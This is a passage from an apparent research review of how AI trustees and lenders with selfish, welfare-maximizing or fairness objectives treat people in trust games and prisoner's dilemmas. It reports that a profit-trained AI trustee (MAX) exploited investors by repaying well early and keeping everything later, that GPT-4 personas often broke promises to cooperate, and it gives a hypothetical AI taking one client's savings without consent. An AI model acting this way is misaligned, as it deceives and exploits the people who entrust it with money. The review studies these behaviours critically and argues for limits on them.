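The exponent of 22 did best in simulations. If the rule starts sharing earlier, people who return to the game get too little to take part properly. Players could give back only whole units, so anyone offered less than 1 couldn't repay at all.

In a second experiment, players took home about the same total under this simple rule as under the AI, and more under both than under the proportional rule. The simple rule also led to less inequality than the other two. The researchers then trained a new AI on more data and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. The new AI produced a higher total but more inequality.

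Players still clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. This may be partly because it led to less inequality. It may also be because the researchers told players how the simple rule worked, but told those with the AI only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A better explanation of the AI's behavior might have narrowed the gap, though a neural network's decisions are hard to explain in a few sentences. An operator has a good reason to use a rule it can state openly if that rule produces nearly the same total.

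The AI's advantage over the proportional rule didn't depend on players being inexperienced. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Take-home money grew from the first game to the third under the AI and shrank under the proportional rule, even though the researchers had told players under the proportional rule that keeping 29% would sustain the pool.

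The most useful finding for a lender is that a short suspension can work better than permanent exclusion. But the objective counts only what borrowers keep, so the lender's capital matters only because it makes future loans possible. A real lender would want some of it back. The simple rule also makes one person's credit depend on other people's behavior. Someone who misses a payment gets another chance if the pool is full, but almost nothing if others have drained it. All the players were from the UK and US, and Koster and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to more complex settings.

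A simulation in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) suggests that the approach can work in larger groups. Its players were linked in a network of overlapping pools. Cooperation fell to almost zero with equal shares. With proportional shares, it stayed around 50%, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. A trained AI planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and cut the Gini to about 0.3. It protected players with few connections from running out of resources and kept those with many from accumulating too much. The simulation involved no people, and its players followed a fixed formula for changing their behavior, so it gives much weaker evidence than Koster and colleagues' experiments.

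### Taking from one client to help two others

Total welfare is hardest to defend as an objective when the AI can raise it at the expense of someone who trusted it. Suppose an AI manages money for three clients. One has $10,000 in savings that earn 4%, and the other two each owe $5,000 on credit cards at 20%. The AI could use the savings to pay off both debts and have the borrowers repay the saver after a year. If it charges them no interest, the saver loses $400 and each borrower saves $1,000. Or it could ask the saver to lend the money at 10%.

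| | Saver | Each borrower | All three clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Use the savings without asking, at no interest | −$400 | +$1,000 | +$1,600 |
| Borrow the savings with consent, at 10% | +$600 | +$500 | +$1,600 |

An AI that maximizes the clients' total is indifferent between the last two rows. If there is any chance that the saver will refuse, it prefers not to ask.

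The changes that made the AI repay an investor don't solve this problem. Counting only the clients' gains excludes the operator, but two clients' gains can still outweigh one client's loss. Using logarithms makes the problem worse, because a dollar counts for less when it belongs to the client with savings. Giving extra weight to the worst off also makes it worse if the AI measures how much each client has. The borrowers have less than the saver, so the AI prefers taking the saver's money for free to borrowing it at 10%.

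Measuring what each client gains from using the AI works better. The lowest gain is then −$400 if the AI takes the money and $500 if it arranges the loan, so any extra weight on the lowest gain favors the loan. But if the saver refuses the loan, the AI compares taking the money with doing nothing, and it still takes the money if δ is below 0.8.

Charness and Rabin's experiments include a similar choice, in which one person decided how to divide money between two others, though nobody had entrusted money to anyone. When the options were 400 each or 750 and 375, 54% chose the larger total. When they were 400 each or 1,200 and nothing, 82% chose 400 each. This suggests that many people accept a small loss for one person if another gains a lot, but few will leave someone with nothing. However, only 24 people made the first choice and 22 the second. People would probably object more if the person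 who lost out had trusted the decision-maker with their savings, but the experiment didn't test this.

An AI that looks ahead might leave the savings alone because the saver could find out and withdraw everything. But this protects only clients who check. A firmer solution is to limit the objective. The AI may maximize its clients' total gain, but it can't use one client's money for another without permission, or knowingly leave any client worse off than if it had done nothing. If the saver refuses the loan, the AI must forgo the $1,600 that the three clients together would have gained.

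## Experiments that compare AI partners with different objectives

The formulas predict how an AI with a given objective treats the money people send it, but not how much they will send. An AI that is fair according to the formulas may still do badly if people misread its behavior or take advantage of it. Very few experiments have let people play with AI partners that have different objectives. For example, Koster and colleagues trained a welfare-maximizing manager but tested it only against fixed rules for sharing a pool.

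### Training one trustee to maximize and another to equalize

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, PNAS, 2020) reports an experiment that matches the running example almost exactly. Each participant played ten rounds as the investor, with an AI as the trustee. Participants received $0.40 plus one cent for each unit they earned. Someone who never invested would take home $2.40, and someone who sent everything to a trustee that always split equally would take home $3.40.

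Like Koster and colleagues, the researchers trained their AI against an imitation of people, because learning by trial and error takes far more games than people can play. They did this in three steps.

1. They recorded 232 people playing against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. (The main text says the investor was random, but the supplement describes random repayments, which fits the rest of the design.) People generally invested more after the trustee had repaid a larger share in the previous round.
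2. They trained a small neural network to imitate these people. It learned to predict each person's next investment from what that person had sent and received so far. To keep this simple, the researchers sorted investments into five ranges, from 0–4 units to 17–20.
3. They trained a trustee against the imitation. The trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled money. In each round it saw the latest investment, the round number, and the imitation network's memory and predictions, and it learned which repayments led to the best score over the whole game.

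The researchers trained two versions of the trustee this way and changed only the score. One, called MAX, scored 3x − y in every round, so it maximized its own total. The other, called FAIR, scored nothing until the end, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two sides' total earnings. If FAIR finished with 250 units and the investor with 280, its score was −30.

Then 209 new people played against MAX and 155 against FAIR. During these games, the imitation network tracked each person's choices instead of choosing investments itself, which gave the trustee a running summary of how that person had behaved.

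MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee. The gap between the two sides' total earnings was significantly smaller with FAIR than with either of the other two. The paper charts these totals but doesn't give the numbers. In the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, charts show MAX's simulated earnings ranging from about 260 to 300 units over ten rounds. A human trustee who matched the averages in Johnson and Mislin's review would keep about 190. MAX and FAIR both did slightly worse against real people than against the imitation of them.

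FAIR repaid more than MAX, and people responded by investing more as the game went on. MAX started with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in round 10. Its early repayments also depended on how cautious the investor was. If someone sent only about 4 units in an early round, MAX returned up to 75% of the tripled amount. The investor then got back 9 units and MAX kept 3, so MAX could attract larger investments later at little cost.

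We would expect roughly this from a self-interested trustee that knows when the game ends, except that MAX began to exploit people sooner. It would have had to repay properly for nine rounds against an investor who leaves for good after one bad return, but real people are evidently more forgiving. Anyone who judged MAX by its first few rounds would have thought it generous.

The two trustees had the same training method, data and possible actions, so the difference in their behavior must come from the objective, apart from some luck in training. The imitation network used to build MAX learned from only about 2,300 decisions and, according to the supplement, had just three memory cells. A company with years of customer records could build a much better one, and if it then trained an agent on profit alone, it would be repeating this procedure with customers' real savings.

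The comparison with the random trustee is weaker, because those 232 people had to play first and may have differed from the later participants. The repayment options were also coarse. In theory, a selfish trustee should return slightly more than a third every time, but MAX had no option between 25%, where an investor loses money, and 50%, where an investor makes a good profit. It could only approximate the ideal by mixing high and low repayments, which may explain some of its apparent inconsistency.

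Another experiment in the same paper shows that limits on the total rewards an AI gives out don't prevent this kind of steering. People repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The AI had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could decide in which rounds. The 157 participants chose the AI's target square 70% of the time, mainly because the AI placed the other square's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to pick that square. Similarly, a savings agent required to recommend two banks equally often could still steer the user toward one by recommending the other only when the user is too busy to act.

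### How FAIR differs from an inequity-averse AI

FAIR's objective is based only on inequality, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's formula also counts the AI's own payoff. Suppose an investor sends 5 units every round and gets nothing back. Each side earns 15 per round, or 150 in total. If the investor instead sends 20 and gets 30 back, each side earns 300 in total. Both games get a perfect score of zero under FAIR's objective, but the second scores much higher under Fehr and Schmidt's. FAIR would also be willing to destroy its own money if it were ahead and had no way to pay the investor. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out by keeping β below 1.

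FAIR encouraged people to invest more because it couldn't equalize earnings when investments were too small. An investor who sends less than 5 units finishes the round ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. In early rounds, FAIR repaid generously to attract larger investments, much as MAX did. In later rounds, its repayments became more proportional to what people sent.

FAIR also compared totals over the whole game instead of each round separately. An inequity-averse trustee that considers one round at a time returns nothing on an investment of 4, whereas FAIR might return 9 to build trust. A small test investment is therefore less likely to make FAIR look selfish. A designer who wants an inequity-averse AI should probably have it consider the whole relationship too.

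But balancing totals can make individual rounds look unfair. If FAIR returned 9 on that first investment of 4, the investor would have 25 units and FAIR would have 3. If the investor then sent 20 units in what both knew was the last round, FAIR would have to return 19 to equalize the totals at 44 each, rather than the 30 that would split that round's proceeds evenly. The investor would lose a unit in that round and might feel cheated, despite having gained 5 on the first investment.

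### Language models with selfish, cooperative and fair instructions

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, National Science Review, 2026) came closest to comparing all three objectives. In the experiment, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Before choosing, each player sent their partner two messages. Depending on the group, the partner was another student or the language model GPT-4 with one of three personas.

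Wang, Song and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, a preprint of the same study, give the exact instructions. The selfish agent's only aim was to maximize its own payoff. The cooperative agent was supposed to maximize both sides' payoffs and help its partner. The fair agent was also supposed to maximize its own payoff, but to value fairness and the partner's payoff and feelings too, while putting itself first. These are the payoffs:

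| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 70 each | agent 10, partner 80 |
| Agent defects | agent 80, partner 10 | 40 each |

We can calculate what an agent with each formal objective would do. A self-interested agent defects because it earns 80 rather than 70 if its partner cooperates, and 40 rather than 10 if its partner defects. An agent that maximizes the sum cooperates because this raises the total from 90 to 140 if its partner cooperates, and from 80 to 90 if its partner defects. An inequity-averse agent's choice depends on what it expects its partner to do. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 70 to the agent, while defecting is worth 80 − 0.6 × 70 = 38. Cooperating with a defector is worth 10 − 70 = −60, while defecting is worth 40. The agent therefore cooperates only if it thinks the probability that its partner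 will cooperate is above about 76%.

GPT-4 almost always cooperated with the cooperative persona, usually defected with the selfish one, and usually cooperated with the fair one.

The next table compares how often people cooperated with each agent and with a human partner. The numbers are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

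| Partner | People knew it was a machine | People knew only that it might be one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair agent | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Cooperative agent | −0.52 | −0.19 |
| Selfish agent | −0.97 | −0.46 |

Only the fair agent drew about as much cooperation as a human partner. People cooperated less with an agent that kept defecting, but they also cooperated much less with one that never defected, mainly when they knew it was a machine. People may therefore feel freer to take advantage of a generous machine than of a generous person.

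The experiment could easily have missed a small machine penalty, so the nonsignificant result doesn't show that the penalty was zero. With 144 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if d was about 0.33 or more. People also broke their promises to the fair agent more often than their promises to other people. Overall cooperation was still similar, at least partly because more conversations with the fair agent ended in an agreement to cooperate. The first preprint, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), reports that 87.5% of conversations with the fair agent ended this way.

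### What the result means for a trustee

This result is more relevant to an AI that lends money or ships goods first than to an AI trustee, because people can take what the lender or seller gives and return nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects against a cooperative agent gains 10 and reduces the agent's payoff by 60. An investor has no such incentive. If a trustee returns everything, the investor earns the most by sending all 20 units, so the result does not imply that people will invest less with a generous trustee.

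Wang and colleagues also made sure that nobody met the same partner twice, because they wanted to know whether people cooperate when they can't benefit from it later. An agent couldn't punish someone in round 4 for cheating it in round 3, or reward them for being kind. A savings agent's user, however, deals with the same agent for years. The cooperative agent might do better in that setting if people came to value the relationship, or worse if they learned that it never retaliates, but the experiment didn't test this.

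The personas are also written in ordinary language rather than as utility functions, so nobody knows what values of α and β "fair-minded" corresponds to, and they seem to vary between models. In simulated games among AI agents, GPT-4 with the fair persona generally cooperated more and broke fewer promises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same persona. All the models in the study are now several generations old, so a designer who copies the fair prompt into a current model may get an agent that weighs its own interest against other people's differently.

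The participants were mostly university students in China, with an average age of 20. They earned about 63 yuan (roughly $9) each, including the fee for showing up. Wang and colleagues advise caution about applying the findings to other cultures and populations.

### Why an AI shouldn't break promises to win cooperation

The fair agent sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to all the games with agents and found that people cooperated most when agents broke a few of their promises, less when they broke none, and much less when they broke many. The published coefficients imply that cooperation peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises.

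The study gives designers no good reason to make an agent break a few promises. The curve combines the three personas. The cooperative agent kept all its promises, the fair one broke some and the selfish one broke most, so the curve may largely repeat the finding that people cooperated most with the fair agent. The fair agent also differed in what it wrote, how it argued and whom it defected against, and any of these could explain why people cooperated with it. The researchers say their findings are correlations and don't establish causation.

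The fair agent's reasons for defecting suggest a less troubling explanation. People may have responded well to an agent that wouldn't let others exploit it, and the broken promises may have been a side effect. According to experts who read its written reasoning, the agent broke promises mainly to avoid a loss or an unequal outcome. By the calculation above, an inequity-averse agent might promise to cooperate, then defect because a half-hearted reply left it less than 76% sure that its partner would cooperate.

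An experiment to test this would have to vary one thing at a time. One group could face a fair agent that sometimes breaks promises, and another could face an agent that cooperates equally often but never promises anything it won't do. The second agent could say "I'll cooperate if I believe you will" and decline to commit when it has doubts. If people cooperated equally with both, the lies would be unnecessary. Even if the lying agent got slightly more cooperation, deception should still be banned, because a client who has handed over savings needs to be able to rely on what the agent says.

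Wang and colleagues found that 99.4% of the time, the selfish agent declared an intention to cooperate, but it then usually defected. Its instructions gave it a selfish aim and asked it to write a message that would convince its partner, but never told it to lie. The fair agent declared an intention to cooperate 99.9% of the time, the cooperative agent 100% and people 83.3%, so people couldn't learn much about an agent's objective from its promises. An operator that combines a profit objective with a request for persuasive messages should expect false promises too.

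How much people say they trust an AI may not predict how much they cooperate with it. Participants rated both the fair and the cooperative agent as more trustworthy than human partners, the fair agent by more than a standard deviation, yet they cooperated much less with the cooperative one. Perceived trustworthiness significantly predicted cooperation with human partners but not with agents. People cooperated more with agents they considered intelligent and fair, and they rated the cooperative agent as less intelligent than a person.

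The best predictor was what participants thought other people would do. Those who played with the fair agent expected the most cooperation from other participants, while those who played with the cooperative agent were divided over whether others would return its cooperation or exploit it. However, participants answered these questions after the game, so their own choices may have shaped their answers.

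### Comparisons that involve only AI agents

Simulations can compare more objectives because they don't need human participants. In a simulation reported in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of learning agents in two simple video games. Both agents in a pair always had the same objective, which varied from pair to pair.

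In the game Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. An agent that leaves the orchard to clean the river earns nothing for doing so. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them on the map. The researchers compared an egoist that maximized its own points, a utilitarian that maximized the average of both agents' points, and an inequity-averse agent based on Fehr and Schmidt's formula. They also tested their own objective, which combines concern for the other agent with concern for equality:

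(w × own rewardʳ + (1 − w) × other's rewardʳ)^(1/r)

Here w is the weight on the agent's own reward. If r = 1, this is a weighted sum, and as r falls, unequal rewards count for less. In Cleanup they set w to 0.3 and r to 0.2, so the agents gave more weight to their partner's reward than to their own. In the running example, if a trustee with this objective received 60 units in the last round and the investor had nothing left, the trustee would return about 45.

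| Objective | Cleanup: total reward per step | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest: total reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egoist | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Utilitarian | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

The utilitarian pairs earned more than the egoists in both games. But in every run of Cleanup, one utilitarian did the cleaning while the other only collected apples. An objective that contains only total reward takes no account of who does the work, or of who keeps the money in the trust game. The inequity-averse agents reduced inequality mainly because the agent that didn't clean left some apples for the other, which did little to increase the number of apples. In Harvest, they had the lowest total reward. The egoists had the most equal rewards in that game because both agents depleted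 the apples at about the same rate.

The combined objective did best, which fits the argument for adding some concern for the worst off to total welfare. But Wei and colleagues tried several settings for it in each game and chose among them, which may have given it an advantage over the other objectives. The Harvest comparison also used only one random starting point for each objective. More importantly, agents with the combined objective never have to deal with a selfish partner when their partners share that objective. They rarely punished free riders, and could lose a lot if they met people who wanted to exploit them.

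In the simulations in Wang and colleagues' preprint, four language models played the prisoner's dilemma with every combination of selfish, cooperative and fair personas. Fair agents cooperated significantly less with selfish partners than with the others. Such simulations can check whether an agent tells partners apart, but they can't show whether people would trust that agent with money.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

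No published study appears to give an AI trustee all three objectives and test each one with people in the same repeated trust game, but several cover part of this comparison. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people played a single round with an AI trustee after learning that its objective was to maximize its own points. The study tested no other objective. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), researchers gave learning agents an individualistic or a prosocial objective, but none was inequity-averse. They also made some agents clumsy by replacing each of their actions with 50% probability, which helps to separate the effect of an agent's objective from that of poor execution.

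In other experiments, the partner follows a script instead of pursuing an objective. *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning* describes a repeated trust game in which one simulated trustee returned between 100% and 200% of the original investment and another returned between 50% and 100%. In *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, an algorithm cooperated either 75% or 25% of the time. Scripts can show how people react to generous or stingy behavior, but they don't adapt to the investor, so they can't reproduce MAX's tactic of paying cautious investors well at first. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports a trust game that varied how warm and competent the trustee seemed, rather than its objective.

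The missing experiment could start from the method of Dezfouli and colleagues, since it lets researchers change only the objective. The self-interested trustee could keep MAX's score. The inequity-averse trustee should use Fehr and Schmidt's formula with stated values of α and β. The welfare-maximizing trustee would need extra weight on the worst off, so that it repays in the last round. All three should be able to repay in steps of one unit, so that a selfish trustee can offer 21 out of 60 and a fair one can make an equal split.

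A harder problem is that an ordinary trust game barely distinguishes two of the objectives. In the last round, the inequity-averse trustee and the welfare-maximizing one both split the money equally. People would react to both in the same way, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the choice between these objectives doesn't matter. The game therefore needs some rounds in which the two trustees would act differently. For example, after a split of 30 units each, the trustee could choose whether to pay 2 units to give the investor another 10. This raises the total by 8, so a welfare-maximizing trustee accepts unless its extra weight on the worst off (δ) is above 0.8. An inequity-averse trustee refuses, because paying costs it money and leaves it with less than the investor.

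Each person should keep the same partner throughout. Some games should have a known last round and others an uncertain end, say with p = 0.9, since a self-interested trustee should behave very differently in the two. The imitation network would need new recordings of people playing the open-ended games. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such a network predicts poorly in situations its training data didn't cover, and a clever trustee tends to push the game into those situations.

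Experimenters would also have to control what people know about the trustee. They should tell everyone the same thing about who receives the AI's earnings, because this strongly affects how people treat a machine. They could tell half of the participants the AI's objective at the start and have the others infer it from repayments. Comparing the two halves would show whether people invest more with a fair trustee because they know it is fair or because it pays them well.

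Testing three objectives, each with and without disclosure, would require six groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups requires about 175 people in each. The total would be about 1,050 people, fewer than Wang and colleagues recruited. A comparison with human trustees would take another 175 pairs. Adding the uncertain end as a separate condition would double these numbers, unless each person played both versions.

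The main outcome should be how much money the investors finish with. Researchers often measure trust by the amount people send, but a trustee like MAX can score well on that measure by persuading people to send money and then keeping it. The experiment should also report the gap between the two sides' final earnings, how much the trustee repays in the last round, and whether people would choose the same partner again.

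| Study | Who played | What it varied | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | People with one AI trustee for ten rounds | Objective: own earnings or equal totals | Investments, repayments, earnings and the gap between them |
| Wang and colleagues | People with a new human or GPT-4 partner each round | Persona: selfish, cooperative or fair; whether people knew they faced a machine | Cooperation, agreements, broken promises and opinions of the partner |
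| Wei and colleagues | AI agents only | Objective: egoist, utilitarian, inequity-averse or combined | Total reward, equality, and how much each agent worked |
| *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* | People with an AI trustee for one round | How humanlike the AI was | Points sent and reported trust |
| *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* | People with learning agents | Objective: individualistic or prosocial; how clumsy the agent was | Perceived warmth and competence |
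| *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning* | People with two scripted trustees over many rounds | Script: generous or stingy | Points sent |
| *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* | People and an algorithm, switching roles | How often the algorithm cooperated | Whether people trusted, and whether they honored trust |
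| *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* | People with an AI or human trustee | How warm and competent the trustee seemed | Amount sent |

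## Keeping people from exploiting a generous AI

An AI that lends money or ships goods before payment is in the position of the investor in the trust game, and a person decides whether to repay it. A welfare-maximizing AI is especially easy to exploit because it may keep lending to someone who never repays. How much it loses depends on how much people choose to repay a machine.

### How people treat a machine that trusts them

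*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with almost 2,000 people in the United States. In the experiment closest to lending, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each side or trust the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. A point was worth two cents, so betraying the first player earned the second an extra 60 cents. The researchers programmed the AI to trust as often as people did.

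Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. They seem to have exploited the AI even though they expected it to be as cooperative as a person. Before the choice, 83% had predicted that the AI would trust them, compared with 79% for a human partner. People were also just as willing to trust an AI as a person when they moved first.

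A desire to earn more than the AI doesn't explain this. Karpus and colleagues also used a game in which people who betrayed a cooperative partner earned more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. In that game, people cooperated about as often with an AI (80%) as with a person (86%).

Another game tested how people respond to pure kindness. The AI could secure a payoff for itself or take a risk that could benefit only the participant. If it took the risk, the participant could keep four stars, worth 50 cents each, or split them equally with the AI. Only 22% of participants shared with a kind AI, while 43% shared with a kind person. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

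Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more if companies and governments announce that it will always be benevolent. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if a robot is "cooperative no matter what, we will use it to our selfish interest".

The effect varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who received the same instructions in translation, with the American participants.

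| Second players who chose the equal split | Human partner | AI partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The paper describes the effect as absent in Japan, because the gap of ten percentage points there wasn't statistically significant. But across its two games, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed. A safer conclusion is that the effect was weaker in Japan, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated equally with both kinds of partner, but the difference between the countries wasn't significant.

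Guilt may explain part of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation.

In these games, no person lost money when someone cheated the AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a person does lose money. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for another participant, who received whatever it earned. People trusted their partner 74% of the time when a human was deciding and 62% when ChatGPT was. They also returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them.

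That is a much smaller drop in repayment than the American one above, although the games differed. It may even be somewhat exaggerated, because each participant made one choice for a human decision-maker and another for ChatGPT, which draws attention to the difference. Unlike the American participants, these participants expected less of the AI and rated it as less trustworthy and cooperative than a person.

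Dvorak and colleagues found no drop when participants knew that ChatGPT might be making the decisions but couldn't tell whether it was. This might tempt a lender to hide its AI, which would be dishonest and could backfire. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine may start to exploit other humans too.

### Why people cooperated after one conversation

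The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos seems to contradict these results, since a single chat with GPT-5.2 raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. With a chat before every round, people cooperated in 85% of rounds with the AI and 76% with another person, so there was no sign that they cooperated less with a machine. The difference was borderline significant overall and almost disappeared in the last three games.

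One important difference is that cheating the AI could have later consequences in Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemma. In the American trust game, someone who betrayed the AI gained 30 points and never met it again. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while someone who defected against a cooperator earned 37. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so on average four more rounds followed. Someone who defected once gained 7 points, but if the AI then stopped cooperating, that person lost 13 points in every later round, or 52 on average. Even a selfish person should therefore want to cooperate with an AI that responds this way.

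People who couldn't chat had the same incentive to cooperate, but about 40% of them seem to have followed a strategy of always defecting. The AI opened with cooperation in nearly every game, with or without chat, and when cooperation broke down without chat, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases. Chat probably changed what people knew about how the AI would play. In chats before a game, the AI almost always stated a rule, such as answering a defection with a defection in the next round, which let people know that cooperation was profitable in the repeated game.

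Neither repeated interaction nor conversation alone seems to be enough to keep people from exploiting a generous AI. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* used 64 rounds without chat, and people's willingness to honor trust fell faster with an algorithm than with a supposed human. The algorithm trusted people in 75% of its turns whatever they had done, so cheating it had no penalty. The points also weren't worth any money, which limits what we can conclude. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people could chat but never met the same partner twice, and they cooperated less with an agent that always cooperated than with a fair-minded one.

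Culture is a less likely explanation for the high cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos recruited students at two British universities, and Karpus, Shirai and colleagues say earlier research found that people in Britain exploit cooperative machines much as Americans do.

It also matters who loses money. Von Schenk and colleagues found that participants shared much more with a machine when a person received its earnings. People may feel less sympathy for a company or institution. In some of their later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told people that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. A lender owned by its members could truthfully tell borrowers that missed payments reduce what other members earn. A large bank should expect this kind of appeal to be less effective.

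The evidence for chat has two weaknesses. Anwar and Georgalos didn't test people playing other people without chat, so they can't say whether chat removed a machine penalty, or how large it was. They also ran the AI games without chat at a different university from the other AI games. They don't expect the difference in location to matter, and it probably can't explain a gap of 35 percentage points on its own, but it may have contributed.

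### Three rules for lending again

An AI lender that wants people to repay should therefore have a rule for responding to missed payments and explain it before the first loan. The simplest candidates are:

- **Unconditional generosity:** lend every time, whatever the borrower has done.
- **Tit-for-tat:** lend the first time, then copy the borrower's last move. As von Schenk and colleagues recount, this strategy won a tournament of computer programs that Robert Axelrod organized in the 1980s.
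- **Generous tit-for-tat:** do the same, but forgive some missed payments at random. In the example below, the lender forgives one in three.

Tit-for-tat needs a small change before a lender can use it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who has defected can make up for it by cooperating in the next round. But a borrower who gets no loan has nothing to repay, so a lender that waited for a repayment before lending again would wait forever. Here, tit-for-tat means that the lender skips one loan after a default and then lends again.

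Suppose an AI lender receives 20 units in each of four rounds. When it lends them, the borrower turns them into 60 and is supposed to repay 30. If the AI lends every time and the borrower always repays, each finishes with 120. If the AI never lends, it finishes with 80 and the borrower with nothing.

Now suppose the borrower misses the repayment in round 2 but repays every other loan. The borrower may have kept the 60 units or lost them all in a failed business venture. The lender can't tell which, and gets nothing back in that round either way. The table shows what each side earns over the four rounds, with permanent exclusion as a comparison.

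| Rule | Lender | Borrower who kept the money | Borrower who lost it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional generosity | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (average) | 83 | 130 | 70 |
| Tit-for-tat | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Permanent exclusion | 70 | 90 | 30 |

The lender loses 30 units from the missed repayment and another 10 by not lending in round 3, when this borrower would have repaid. The borrower loses 30 from the skipped round, so under tit-for-tat it finishes with 120, the same as if it had repaid every time. If the lender were unconditionally generous, the borrower would gain 30 units by cheating.

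The table assumes that the borrower misses one payment under every rule, and on that assumption unconditional generosity seems best for the lender. But a borrower who knows that the AI will always lend has no financial reason to repay. Someone who never repays would take all 80 of an unconditional lender's units, while a tit-for-tat lender would still have 40 after four rounds and one that permanently excludes defaulters would have 60.

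One skipped loan is barely enough to deter cheating even when both sides are sure that the relationship will continue. If it continues with probability p = 0.9 after each round, losing the next loan costs the borrower only 0.9 × 30 = 27 units on average, less than the 30 gained by keeping the money. If the lender skips two loans, the expected cost is

30 × (0.9 + 0.9²) = 51.3

A lender that skips two loans can afford to forgive some missed payments. If it forgives a share g of them, cheating doesn't pay as long as

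(1 − g) × 51.3 ≥ 30

so it can forgive up to about 41%. If it skipped only one loan, it couldn't forgive any. A designer who wants a forgiving lender should therefore make the suspension longer than the minimum needed to deter cheating.

This calculation assumes that a suspended borrower can't invest without a new loan. A borrower who can keep reinvesting the lender's money, as borrowers could in Brown and Serra-Garcia's experiment, loses less from a suspension. None of these rules deters cheating in a round that the borrower knows is the last.

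Generous tit-for-tat has an advantage if borrowers also retaliate. Suppose a payment fails because of a bank error, and the borrower keeps the money in round 4 out of annoyance at losing the round 3 loan. The lender finishes with 50 units instead of 80. Forgiving the missed payment immediately would have prevented this. But forgiving at random treats identical borrowers differently, which would be hard to justify to the one who was refused. A lender can usually do better by looking into why the payment is missing.

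A designer also shouldn't leave the length of a suspension to the language model. Without chat, GPT-5.2 answered defections by defecting for 2.4 rounds on average, often until the game ended, while people were much more forgiving.

### Rewards and penalties together

Suspending credit is a penalty, but a lender can also reward people who repay, for example with larger loans or lower interest. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such incentives reduce the machine penalty. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each person decided how many tokens to put into a shared pool, and the researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Contributors therefore got back only 0.4 tokens for each one they put in, so everyone was tempted to keep their own tokens and share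 in what the others contributed.

The researchers told some people that their three partners were machines, but every partner was a person. They used this deception because people playing with actual machines might have contributed less in response to how the machines played. In some versions of the game, players could also pay to reward or punish one another after each round. The table shows how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

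| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, and they saw only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

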